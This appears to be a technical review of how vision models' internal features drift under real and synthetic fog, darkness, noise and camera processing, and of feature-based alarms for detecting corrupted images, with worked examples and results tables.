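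These results are compatible with the severity-controlled correlation in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*. Within one model, the classifier and the scale of the embedding stay fixed, so a corruption that causes twice as much drift is more likely to move some images across a decision boundary. Between models, the scale, the common part of the embedding and the decision directions all differ, so the same cosine similarity can correspond to a trivial change in one model and a severe one in another.

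### From whole embeddings to named features

The few comparisons that use smaller units have mixed results. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on blur raised accuracy by ten points without making the sparse codes noticeably more stable. The hyperbolic concept bottleneck had both more stable concepts and more accurate labels than its baseline for most corruptions, and the stable half of a ResNet's first-stage channels gave a smaller gap between clean and corrupted accuracy. Each comparison covers only a few models, or parts of one model, so none can establish whether stable named features generally accompany robust predictions.

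The decision-direction argument suggests a more informative test. An SAE writes an activation as a constant plus a sum of features, $\sum_k z_kd_k$, plus a leftover error $e$. Suppose it is trained on the layer just before a linear classifier. Let $g$ be the difference between the classifier's weights for "dog" and for "sheep". When fog changes the activation, the dog's lead over the sheep changes by exactly

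$$\sum_k (z'_k-z_k)\,(g\cdot d_k) + g\cdot(e'-e)$$

Each term in the sum is one feature's drift multiplied by that feature's influence on the decision. In a made-up case with three features, no change in the leftover error and a clean lead of 0.7, the terms might be:

| Feature | Change in fog | Effect on the lead per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | +2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grass | −1.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
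| Fur | −0.4 | 2.0 | −0.8 |

The lead falls by 0.9, so the model now predicts "sheep". Nearly all of the fall comes from fur, the feature that drifted the least. An average over the three drifts would mostly reflect haze, which drifted the most but contributed nothing to the fall.

The sum equals the change in the lead by construction, so it will always account for the error. It is not yet known how much of the loss comes from features that people can name. One could measure this on ImageNet-C by computing the contributions for every image that a corruption causes the model to mislabel, separately for each corruption type and severity. One could then check whether the fur was still visible in the images where the fur feature fell. A large leftover term would mean that the model could still make mistakes even if the named features stayed perfectly stable.

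## Do the findings hold for real weather, lighting and cameras?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from photographs that researchers degraded with software to imitate fog, snow and darkness. An engineer whose camera faces real fog needs to know whether features drift the same way there. Few researchers have examined models' internals under real conditions, and most of those who did were studying cameras or simulators, not weather.

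### How real fog and darkness differ from their imitations

Real fog hides distant things more than near ones. A standard formula for the colour of a foggy pixel is

$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

where $J$ is the pixel's colour in clear air, $A$ is the colour of the fog, $d$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ is the density of the fog. If $\beta$ is 0.03 per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 5%. The fog in ImageNet-C takes no account of distance.

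In real fog, a grass feature might therefore work on the verge beside the car and fail on a distant hillside. A single similarity score for the whole frame would mix the two. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested five object detectors on stop signs in a driving simulator. Fog and a low sun did the most harm, and the harm grew with distance. A distant sign also covers fewer pixels, so fog may not explain all of that increase. They compared the results with footage from a real vehicle only qualitatively, and measured detections, not features.

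Darkness is harder to imitate because the camera adjusts to it. The camera can raise its sensitivity (ISO), which adds noise, keep the shutter open longer, which blurs anything that moves, or open the aperture wider, which leaves less of the scene in focus. A photograph taken at night may be dark, noisy and blurred at once, in proportions that depend on the camera's settings. ImageNet-C, by contrast, applies one corruption at a time to a finished image.

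Photos taken in real weather also rarely have a clean version for comparison. A researcher can return to a foggy street on a clear day, but the cars and the light will have changed, and those changes cause drift too. Researchers can photograph the street on two clear days and use the drift between those photos as a baseline. They can also test a frozen probe against labels, which doesn't require paired images.

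### Does synthetic weather predict performance in real weather?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the two kinds of corruption using models that label every pixel of a street scene. The models had learned from Cityscapes, a set of ordinary driving photographs. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a dataset of real driving photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. They then computed the correlation across models between the two scores:

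| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones when comparing models. The overall correlation partly supports this, but better models tend to do better on every test, which alone would produce a fairly high correlation. More worryingly, scores in synthetic fog explain only about 12% of the variation in scores in real fog, less than scores in synthetic frost do. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

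These correlations concern final outputs, so they don't show whether a feature that survives synthetic snow also survives real snow. ACDC could help answer that because its photographs are labelled at every pixel. Researchers could repeat the Network Dissection test on them and check whether a vegetation unit still responds to vegetation in real fog, scoring the near and far parts of the scene separately.

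### One picture, many camera settings

Indoors, researchers can take real photographs that also form closely matched pairs. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room. They photographed each one many times, with ceiling lamps on or off and with different combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs.

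Camera settings alone can greatly affect a classifier's accuracy. With the lamps on, a ResNet-50 labelled 79.0% of photographs correctly at the five best settings and 4.5% at the five worst, compared with 86.3% on the original files. With automatic exposure, it labelled 34.4% correctly. The largest DINOv2 model was much more accurate, scoring 84.3% with automatic exposure across both lighting conditions.

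Baek and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 in several ways to see whether robustness to digital corruptions carries over to the camera:

| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, resizing and flips only | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| With basic colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| With basic and strong digital changes | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Crops, resizing and flips, plus camera photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
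| All of these | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

A model can improve considerably on synthetic corruptions without improving on images from a real camera. Adding strong digital augmentations to the basic ones during training raised accuracy by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C, which uses synthetic corruptions, but lowered it by 1.3 points on ImageNet-ES, which uses photographs of a screen. Training on camera photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES, but part of that gain may be specific to the camera and screen used, because the test images came from the same setup.

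Some of the photographs that the model labelled best looked washed out to people, while some it labelled worst were easier to make out. This complicates the idea that a feature should stay active as long as people can see the object.

Baek and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up has limits. A screen gives off its own light, and a flat picture casts no shadows. The picture also stays still, so a slow shutter brightens the photograph without adding motion blur. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a follow-up, ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 photographs of objects that don't give off light. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes these objects as printed pictures, photographed under six kinds of lighting. Printed pictures are still flat, and neither dataset includes weather.

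Baek and colleagues report accuracy and detection scores, but nothing about named features. Their photographs would suit such a study, because the settings make it possible to separate effects that usually occur together. The brightness of a photograph is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\text{ISO}\times t}{N^2}$$

where $t$ is the exposure time and $N$ is the aperture number. ISO 250 for a quarter of a second at f/9 therefore gives nearly the same brightness as ISO 16,000 for a thousandth of a second at f/5. But the second photograph uses about 77 times less light, so it is much noisier. If a grass feature works in the first and fails in the second, the likely cause is noise, not darkness. The first photograph is also a better clean reference than the original file, since photographing a screen changes the picture even at good settings.

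### Do models rely on the same things on real and simulated roads?

Simulators offer another way to get pairs. KITTI is a set of real driving videos, and Virtual KITTI 2 recreates some of them in computer graphics with the same camera path. In *C-DFF*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (October 2026) used 2,126 matched pairs of frames to test whether a model relies on the same parts of the scene in the real and rendered versions. They tested a frozen model that predicts a steering angle and two outputs of a frozen network called YOLOP, one marking the drivable area and the other marking the lane lines.

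For each frame, they searched for a small, smooth change to the pixels that would shift the model's output by a set amount. The more a region had to change, the more they took the output to depend on it. A separate network labelled each region as one of 19 concepts, such as road, building or sky. If $M_p$ is the size of the change in cell $p$ of a 16 by 16 grid, the importance of concept $k$ is the average over the $A_k$ cells with that label:

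$$c_k = \frac{1}{\max(1,A_k)}\sum_{p\,\in\,k} M_p$$

The concept-shift vector is the list of importances in the simulated frame minus the list in the real one. The C-DFF score is the average of its squared entries. The largest average shifts were:

| Model | More important in simulation | Less important in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Terrain (+0.0097), wall (+0.0094), sky (+0.0076) | Traffic sign (−0.0090), truck (−0.0062), building (−0.0048) |
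| Drivable area | Car (+0.0030), pole (+0.0030), wall (+0.0025) | Building, fence, truck |
| Lane lines | Wall (+0.0020), sky (+0.0018), pole (+0.0007) | Terrain, fence, traffic sign |

The "concepts" here are regions of the picture, not directions or units inside the model. A shift shows that the output's dependence on the pixels of a wall has changed, but a wall feature in the activations could have stayed the same.

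Imperfect pairing inflates the score, as Safaei and colleagues warn. Suppose the true shift for a concept is 0.002, and small mismatches between the frames add random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The expected squared shift rises from 0.000004 to 0.000104, which is 26 times the true value. The average shift is affected much less because random errors cancel over many pairs, but a consistent misalignment would bias it too. A concept that is missing from one frame gets an importance of zero there. If a truck fills a few cells of the real frame and the labelling network fails to recognise it in the simulated one, the truck appears to have lost all its influence.

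A month later, in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, the group (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) tested how far one can trust such comparisons. They took 96 pairs with exactly matching dimensions and replaced the simulated frames with versions made by ten image generators. For each pair, they measured how well the model's outputs agreed and how far apart its maps of important pixels were. If matching outputs meant that the model used the same evidence, the correlation between agreement and distance would be strongly negative. It was +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. The distance between the models' intermediate activations also predicted the distance between the maps poorly, with correlations no stronger than 0.20 in either direction.

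Weak correlations could mean that the maps are mostly noise. To check, Safaei and colleagues trained one copy of the steering model to base its output on a small patch in the corner of the image, and another to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 frames where both copies agreed equally well with the original model, the first copy's map was concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the chance level, and the second's at 0.7 times. So, at least for steering, the method can detect a model that gives the right output but relies on the wrong part of the image. A similar test didn't work for the two YOLOP outputs.

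The maps still depend on the method used to compute them. A second, simpler method gave distances that agreed closely with the original ones for the drivable area (a rank correlation of 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). That makes the October results for particular concepts doubtful, especially for steering, where the shifts looked largest. Small objects such as poles and signs also fill only a few grid cells, so their figures are noisy.

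Safaei and colleagues did not vary the weather in either study, so neither shows how models behave in fog. But Virtual KITTI 2 includes foggy and rainy versions of its sequences that match the clear versions exactly except for the weather. One could compute the concept shift between clear and foggy simulated frames, then compare it with the shift between real and simulated frames in clear conditions. If the shift from real to simulated frames is as large as the shift from clear to foggy ones, the simulator isn't realistic enough to show how models behave in real fog.

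### Cameras leave traces in the features

Image encoders record how a photograph was taken and processed, even without bad weather. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues trained linear probes on 47 frozen encoders to predict these details, which people often can't see (*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, 2025). For the best encoders trained on images and text, the family that includes CLIP, probes identified the level of JPEG compression on ImageNet with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing among the six levels. Probes predicted sharpening and resizing about as well.

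Camera details are harder to study because people use different cameras for different subjects. A probe might identify a sports photographer's camera from the football in the picture. To prevent this, Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of each image, which removed nearly all recognisable content. Probes on every CLIP-type encoder still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some did so more than 30% of the time. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time.

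These traces can sway what a model takes a picture to show. Ramos and colleagues labelled each test image by finding the most similar stored photographs. Similarity behaves roughly like a sum:

$$\text{similarity} = s_{\text{content}} + s_{\text{processing}}$$

If all the stored photographs have the same compression, the second term is about equal for all of them and the ranking barely changes, even when the test image has a different compression. But if the stored dogs have the same compression as a test photograph of a cat, and the stored cats don't, the second term favours the dogs. Robustness studies usually test the first situation, in which accuracy changed little. In the second, accuracy fell markedly for some models, especially CLIP-type ones.

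The same thing happened with cameras. The researchers photographed 730 scenes with a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photograph of each scene to search for the other. One model almost always found the match when the other candidates came from the match's type of camera, but it succeeded less than 85% of the time when they came from the search photograph's type.

Differences between cameras are a practical problem when fitting a concept activation vector (CAV). If, for example, the photographs of grass come mostly from phones and the random ones from older cameras, the CAV will partly encode the camera. It may then change on a new device, even in perfect weather.

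### Where the traces come from

In *Invisible Shortcuts* (August 2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues traced this sensitivity to encoders' training data. In LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. A model can use such details to help predict the caption, so training rewards it for recording them.

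To test this, they created such links on purpose. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, then recompressed each image with either its class's setting or a random one. The more often they used the class's setting, the better a ResNet-50 trained on those images encoded JPEG compression. It also got better at encoding resizing, camera make and aperture, which they had not linked to the classes. When the links were strong, its accuracy on ordinary images fell. When the settings were entirely random, a probe could identify the compression barely better than chance. But random recompression may also teach a model to ignore compression, so removing the link may not fully explain that last result.

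One study trained CLIP-style models on three equal-sized subsets of LAION, in which the link between an image's topic and its camera settings was weaker than normal, natural or stronger. Stronger links made the models' predictions about image content more sensitive to camera settings, though the pattern in the probes' accuracy was less clear.

The results also depended on depth. In an ordinary ResNet-50, probes recovered compression and resizing well after the second of five blocks, did better after the third and then got worse. This fits Karmacharya and colleagues' finding that early layers reveal corruption better than the last one. But when Stojnić and colleagues strongly linked compression to the classes, its traces kept getting clearer towards the output. So how much of this information reaches the last layer depends partly on the training data.

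### Why a probe can find what a prompt misses

These findings seem to conflict with the conclusion of *Uniformity First* that CLIP represents image quality poorly. In that study, adding the corruption's name to object prompts lowered CLIP's mean accuracy on ImageNet-C from 23.1% to 22.7%. The study also tested whether CLIP could identify the corruption itself, by comparing each image with 15 phrases such as "a photo corrupted by fog". CLIP chose correctly 23.5% of the time, against 6.7% for guessing.

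CLIP's accuracy varied widely between corruptions. It recognised fog 79% of the time, motion blur 76% and defocus blur 69%, but shot noise only 0.7% and impulse noise 0.2%. Scores so far below chance suggest that CLIP hardly ever chose those two phrases for any image. Three of the options were kinds of noise that few people could tell apart by name. If CLIP answered "Gaussian noise" for all three, it would be wrong on two of them even though it had recognised noise.

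But CLIP's representations did contain the information. Zaigrajew and colleagues fitted a direction to them that separated images with shot noise from clean ones almost perfectly, though that is an easier task.

A probe's direction is learned from labelled examples, whereas a prompt's direction is fixed by the text encoder. Suppose an image vector has three coordinates and records compression only in the third. If the text vector for "JPEG compression" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), its dot product with the image vector is the same whether or not the image is compressed. A probe can learn (0, 0, 1) and perfectly separate compressed from uncompressed images.

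A text vector's score can also rise in response to the right corruption but stay below the score for another one. Suppose an ordinary photograph scores 0.25 for the fog phrase and 0.20 for the JPEG phrase, and compression raises the JPEG score to 0.23. CLIP still labels the image "fog" because that score is higher. A threshold fitted to the JPEG score alone would detect the compression.

The mismatch probably comes from CLIP's training, which brings an image's vector close to that of its caption. Captions seldom mention compression or sensor noise, so little in the training would align the words "JPEG compression" with the trace that compression leaves. But if that trace helps to predict what the caption is about, as Stojnić and colleagues argue, training would favour an image encoder that keeps it. People do mention fog and blur, which may be why CLIP recognised them much more often.

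*Uniformity First* also found that the vectors of corrupted images are more similar to each other than those of clean images. The average of $\exp(-\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert^2)$ over pairs of images rose from 0.51 on clean ImageNet to 0.72 on ImageNet-C, which corresponds to a typical cosine similarity rising from roughly 0.67 to 0.83. The paper treats this as a loss of information about the images, but a shared component that records the corruption would also make the vectors more similar.

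A direct comparison would test probes and phrases on the same CLIP model and the same images. It would involve training a probe for each corruption, then measuring how often each phrase scores a corrupted image above a clean one, without comparing the phrases with one another. If the phrases do nearly as well as the probes, the main fault lies in the test's method of choosing an answer. If the probes do much better, CLIP records the corruption in a direction that these phrases don't capture.

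## Can feature drift warn that an image is corrupted?

When a car's camera takes a picture in fog, there is no clean version of that picture, so a monitor must compare its features with those of earlier photographs. The monitor can detect the fog only if it changes the features more than they ordinarily vary between clean photographs.

### An alarm for what?

A corruption alarm should go off when a single image is degraded, a shift alarm when a stream of images stops resembling earlier ones, and an error alarm when the model's prediction is probably wrong.

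Researchers use the term "OOD detection" for all three. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call the task "notoriously ill-defined" because earlier researchers tried to detect new classes, while some recent ones try to detect the model's failures. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that unfamiliar images aren't always dangerous and familiar ones aren't always safe. They would judge a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions.

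An alarm that detects corruption perfectly can still miss most of a model's mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are corrupted, and a model mislabels 35% of the corrupted images and 10% of the clean ones. It makes 35 mistakes on corrupted images and 990 on clean ones. An alarm that flagged exactly the corrupted images would catch only 35 of the 1,025 mistakes, and would also flag 65 images that the model had labelled correctly.

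### Most alarms are false when corruption is rare

Researchers usually score detectors with two numbers. AUROC is the probability that a random ordinary image gets a more normal score than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For FPR95, one sets the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass, then measures the percentage of unfamiliar images that also pass. Lower is better. (The name, short for "false positive rate", makes sense only if "positive" means "ordinary".)

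A detector with an FPR95 of 30 therefore catches 70% of corrupted images and raises false alarms on 5% of clean ones. With 100 corrupted images in 10,000, the expected results are:

| | Corrupted | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 70 | 495 | 565 |
| No alarm | 30 | 9,405 | 9,435 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 12% of the alarms are true. In general, if a share $\pi$ of images is corrupted, the detector catches a share $h$ of them, and it flags a share $f$ of the clean ones, the share of alarms that are true is

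$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

For half of the alarms to be true here, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.7%. If half the images were corrupted, as on a drive through a foggy valley, the same detector with its 5% false-alarm rate would raise 3,500 true alarms and 250 false ones. AUROC and FPR95 would be the same at both corruption rates, because neither depends on how common corruption is.

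### Early monitors recorded the range of each neuron

The simplest way to use internal features as an alarm is to record their values on the training images and warn when a new image's values don't fit that record. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes two versions from earlier work. A min–max monitor stores the lowest and highest value each neuron reaches on the training images, and warns if any neuron goes outside its range. An on-off monitor records each neuron as 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and warns if the combination never occurred in training.

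Min–max monitors are prone to false alarms because they track many neurons at once. If a new image comes from the same source as $n$ training images, the chance that one neuron's value falls outside its training range is $2/(n+1)$. With 100,000 training images, that is only 0.002% for one neuron, but the chance that at least one of 500 neurons falls outside its range can be as high as 1%, which Cheng considers unacceptable for driving. In Cheng's tests of such monitors on a laboratory race track, small changes in daylight caused some of the false alarms.

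Cheng's remedy is to widen the ranges before using them. If $g_j(x)$ is the value of neuron $j$ on training image $x$, the new lower limit is

$$L_j = \min_{x}\ \min_{|\delta|\le\Delta}\ g_j(x+\delta)$$

where $\delta$ stands for any change of at most $\Delta$ to each input value. The upper limit uses maxima instead. In practice, an algorithm computes a cautious estimate of these limits. The monitor then cannot warn about an image that is within $\Delta$ of a training image at every pixel. By the same guarantee, it ignores any haze or noise that small.

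On the track, this reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, while the monitor detected darkness, ice and a construction site about as often as before. At 30 frames a second, that is a drop from about 11 false alarms a minute to about two. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms rarely gave warnings.

A warning that some neuron has left its range doesn't explain much, since most neurons have no known meaning. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues proposed concept-based explanations for OOD detectors in 2023, and newer detectors base the warning itself on features that people can try to name. *Sparsity as a Key*, a 2026 paper, trains a top-k SAE on the vector that summarises the whole image in a vision transformer. Unfamiliar images disrupt the consistent pattern of core features that familiar images share.

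In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, a study of medical images, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) use SAEs to learn concept vectors for each class. They then disturb the model's internal representation along those vectors and check how stable its prediction is. The method needs no clean version of the image because it compares the model's predictions before and after the disturbance.

### How SAID compares an image with its predicted class

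The detector that Karmacharya and colleagues built, called SAID (Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Detection), combines sparse features from several layers:

1. Choose some layers of a frozen classifier and train one top-k SAE on the activations of each. For a ViT-B/16, they used four layers.
2. Run the training images through the model and average the sparse codes of each class at each layer.
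3. For a new image, find the class $\hat c$ that the classifier predicts.
4. At each layer $l$, compute the cosine similarity between the image's code $z_l$ and the predicted class's average code $\mu_{\hat c,l}$.
5. Average the similarities over the set of chosen layers $L$, and raise an alarm if the result is below a threshold.

The score is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\cos(z_l,\mu_{\hat c,l})$$

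Suppose the average code for "dog" is (2, 1, 1, 0) at an early layer and (3, 1, 0) at a late one. A foggy photograph that the model still labels "dog" has the codes (1, 0, 0, 2) and (2, 1, 0). The similarities are 0.37 and 0.99, so the score is 0.68. With a threshold of 0.8, SAID would flag the photograph, but a detector that used only the late layer would not.

Karmacharya and colleagues compared SAID with seven existing detectors, using ImageNet as the familiar data. These are the averages over eight datasets with unfamiliar content, such as new species, textures and chest X-rays, for SAID and four of the seven:

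| Detector | ViT-B/16, AUROC | ViT-B/16, FPR95 | ResNet-50, AUROC | ResNet-50, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAID | 92.4 | 26.4 | 89.6 | 30.5 |
| MDS | 89.4 | 35.2 | 74.0 | 57.8 |
| ViM | 89.3 | 36.0 | 89.3 | 29.3 |
| SHE | 88.9 | 33.9 | 87.5 | 42.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.4 | 37.1 | 87.2 | 34.1 |

SAID was clearly the best on the transformer. On the ResNet it was about level with ViM, which had the lower FPR95.

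The tests for changes in appearance used ImageNet-C, the camera photographs of ImageNet-ES, and ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes. SAID again had the highest average AUROC on both models, with a smaller margin on the ResNet. That average is only a rough guide to performance in fog or noise, because it includes ImageNet-R, whose images are artworks rather than corrupted photographs. SAID's best single layer was also different for the two kinds of image, the last layer for ImageNet-R and an earlier one for ImageNet-C.

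Using earlier layers as well as the last one raised SAID's AUROC on every dataset. Weighting all layers equally worked well overall, although some other weightings did better for particular kinds of shift. Someone who cares only about corruption could try giving the early layers more weight. They would need sample images of the expected corruption to choose the weights, and the detector might be worse at detecting new kinds of object.

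### How much do the sparse features add?

SAID differs from its rivals in two ways, by using sparse features and by using several layers. The nearest-neighbour detector helps to separate the effects of these differences. It normally uses one layer, and flags an image whose activation is far from the closest stored activations of familiar images. When Karmacharya and colleagues added earlier layers, it improved by more than SAID did, whether it used sparse codes or raw activations. Much of the useful information is therefore available without an SAE.

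They reply that SAID still performs better in absolute terms, but the scores they cite appear to come from the standard nearest-neighbour detector, which doesn't use the earlier layers. A fairer test would apply SAID's own score, the cosine with the class average, to raw activations from the same four layers. The closest rival in the table is SHE, which compares an image's raw activation with a stored average for the predicted class, but only at one layer near the output. SAID's 3.5-point lead over SHE on the transformer could come from the SAEs, the extra layers, or both.

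With 1,000 classes and four layers, SAID stores only 4,000 average codes, while a nearest-neighbour detector has to store and search a large set of individual images. But averages of raw activations would be just as compact.

The codes are also not very sparse. In the two later layers of the transformer, each image activates 384 of the 2,048 features, which is half the number of dimensions in the layer (768). Someone who wanted to know why SAID flagged an image would therefore have to read hundreds of active features. Using fewer active features made detection worse, and performance levelled off only beyond 448.

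To test whether the features are meaningful, Karmacharya and colleagues had a vision-language model, GPT-5.5, name each one from the training images that activated it most. They then asked the same model whether the three most active concepts at each layer fitted the picture, using 200 ordinary images and 200 from the datasets with changed appearance. A parallel test used 200 images with unfamiliar content. At every layer, the concepts fitted ordinary images more often than images with changed appearance or unfamiliar content, and the gap was larger in the later layers.

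This is some of the most direct evidence that named features lose accuracy when images change in appearance, but it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from corruption. Only about a third of the 200 images were from ImageNet-C, since they were drawn evenly from the three datasets. They weren't paired with clean originals, and GPT-5.5 may have misread some of the degraded ones. Its instructions were to reject a concept only if the concept clearly didn't fit, and the test included no decoy concepts to measure how often it would accept a wrong name.

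Corruption is easiest to detect in early layers, but the named concepts went wrong most often in late layers. An alarm based on early features might therefore detect fog reliably without showing whether the late "dog" or "grass" features still work.

### Reconstruction error as a safety check

An SAE's failure to reconstruct an activation can also be a sign that the image is corrupted. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* describes SAE features as usable for OOD detection, but its experiments measure how well SAEs reconstruct unfamiliar images and how accurately a classifier labels shifted images from SAE features. They don't show how often a warning would be correct. With DINOv2, using SAE features raised classification accuracy on a set of difficult natural photographs from 58.2% to 61.8%, but lowered it on ImageNet-R from 75.2% to 66.3%.

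Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Interpretability: When, Why, and How Sparse Autoencoders Enable Label-Free Visual Steering*, use reconstruction error to make an actual decision. Their method, VS2, tries to improve CLIP's labels by strengthening whichever sparse features are active in an image. If $x$ is the image's activation, $b$ the centre that the SAE has learned, and $\epsilon$ the reconstruction minus $x$, the result (before rescaling to the original length) is

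$$x + \alpha(x-b) + \alpha\epsilon$$

The middle term exaggerates whatever makes the image distinctive, and $\alpha$ controls how much. The last term is an unwanted error that grows with the square root of the image's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). On CIFAR-100, where the FVU was about 0.21, the error was a little under half the size of the middle term. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, the FVU was about 1.93, which makes the error larger than the middle term.

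VS2 therefore has a gate that leaves an image alone if its FVU is too high. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on images from CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet, then tried it on those three datasets and six others. With the threshold set so that 95% of the training images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet would pass, the results included:

| Dataset | Accuracy without steering (%) | Steering every image (%) | With the gate (%) | Images steered with the gate (%) |
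|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 99.97 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.6 | 59.7 | 58.4 | 92.2 |
| CUB-200 | 51.8 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 0.04 |
| Aircraft | 24.9 | 18.6 | 24.9 | 0.0 |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8 | 45.8 | 51.8 | 0.5 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 31.6 | 30.8 | 31.4 | 63.2 |

The gate prevented nearly all the damage on birds, aircraft and scenes. It failed on satellite images, which look nothing like the training images, and still steered most of them. A stricter threshold steered 54% of them and gave an accuracy of 30.4%, lower than with no gate.

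Image size may explain this pattern. CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and EuroSAT images are only 32 or 64 pixels wide, so they look blurred when enlarged to CLIP's input size. The gate accepted most of these and rejected nearly all the full-sized bird photographs, even though the SAE's training data included birds. FVU may therefore partly measure image sharpness. If so, blurring a bird photograph could lower its FVU and make the gate accept it, whereas a corruption alarm should reject it.

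Chatzoudis and colleagues didn't test corruptions, so this remains a guess. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that corruption raised the average FVU of SAEs trained on a broad collection of web images. But flagging single images also requires little overlap between the FVUs of clean and corrupted images, which an average doesn't measure.

### When a driving model changes its explanation

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested an alarm based on a driving model's written reasoning. The model, Alpamayo R1, plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds and gives a reason in words, such as keeping its distance because there is a vehicle ahead. They ran the model on 1,996 driving scenes, then again with synthetic fog, noise, darkness or glare added to the camera images. The alarm went off if any word of the explanation changed. They counted a corrupted case as unsafe if its planned path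 differed from the clean one by more than 5 metres.

| Condition | Explanation changed (%) | Path changed by over 5 m (%) | Alarms that were right (%) | Unsafe events caught (%) | False-alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 16.9 | 18.1 | 81.9 | 76.5 | 3.7 |
| Heavy fog | 33.8 | 47.3 | 84.1 | 60.0 | 10.2 |
| Darkness | 39.0 | 51.7 | 84.2 | 63.5 | 12.8 |
| Mild noise | 18.1 | 18.8 | 81.8 | 78.7 | 4.1 |
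| Severe noise | 52.7 | 70.6 | 84.9 | 63.3 | 27.1 |

Across all conditions, the path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it didn't. A changed explanation worked best as a warning in mild conditions, where an early warning would be most useful. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suspect that under severe noise the model falls back on likely phrases, so the explanation can stay fluent and unchanged while the path goes wrong.

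This alarm monitors the model's text output, not its internal features. It also needs a clean frame, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge isn't available in deployment. They don't claim to have built a working monitor.

The share of correct alarms was high largely because unsafe events were common in the test. If only 1% of frames were unsafe, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean that 17% of warnings were correct in light fog and only 6% in heavy fog.

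"Unsafe" is also a strong word for what they measured. As defined, the distance combines the gaps at all 64 points of the path, so 5 metres could mean a gap of about 0.6 metres at each point. A path can also change without getting worse. Heavy fog changed 47% of the paths by more than 5 metres, but the average distance from the path actually driven rose only from 2.00 to 2.09 metres.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest two substitutes for the clean frame but tested neither. One is to compare explanations between consecutive frames and look for sudden changes that nothing in the scene accounts for. The other is to train a small classifier on pairs of clean and corrupted images to recognise corruption from a single frame.

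Both ideas would also work for internal features, though comparing consecutive frames could miss gradual changes in weather. A splash of mud changes the features at once, but at ten frames a second, fog that thickens over ten minutes spreads its effect over 6,000 frames. Each frame would look almost the same as the one before, so the monitor would need to keep an older reference.

### Pooling evidence over a stream

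Fog usually lasts for many frames, so it is much easier to detect in a stream than in a single image. The detector that catches 70% of corrupted images and raises false alarms on 5% of clean ones could warn only when it flags at least 8 of 20 consecutive images. If its mistakes are independent, 20 foggy images would trigger the warning 99.9% of the time, and 20 clean images would trigger it about three times in a million. If the 100 corrupted images among the 10,000 arrive as five complete blocks of 20, the expected number of false warnings drops from 495 to about 0.001.

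Real mistakes aren't independent across frames. If an unusual building sets off a false alarm in one frame, it will probably do so in the next 19. Combining frames taken further apart reduces the problem but delays the warning.

Pooling also helps less if corruption affects single images at random, as it might with a faulty data link. The detector then flags 565 of the 10,000 images, compared with about 500 if all were clean. That difference is three times the usual random variation, so it is fairly good evidence that something is wrong. But it doesn't show which images are corrupted, and detecting it requires the whole batch.

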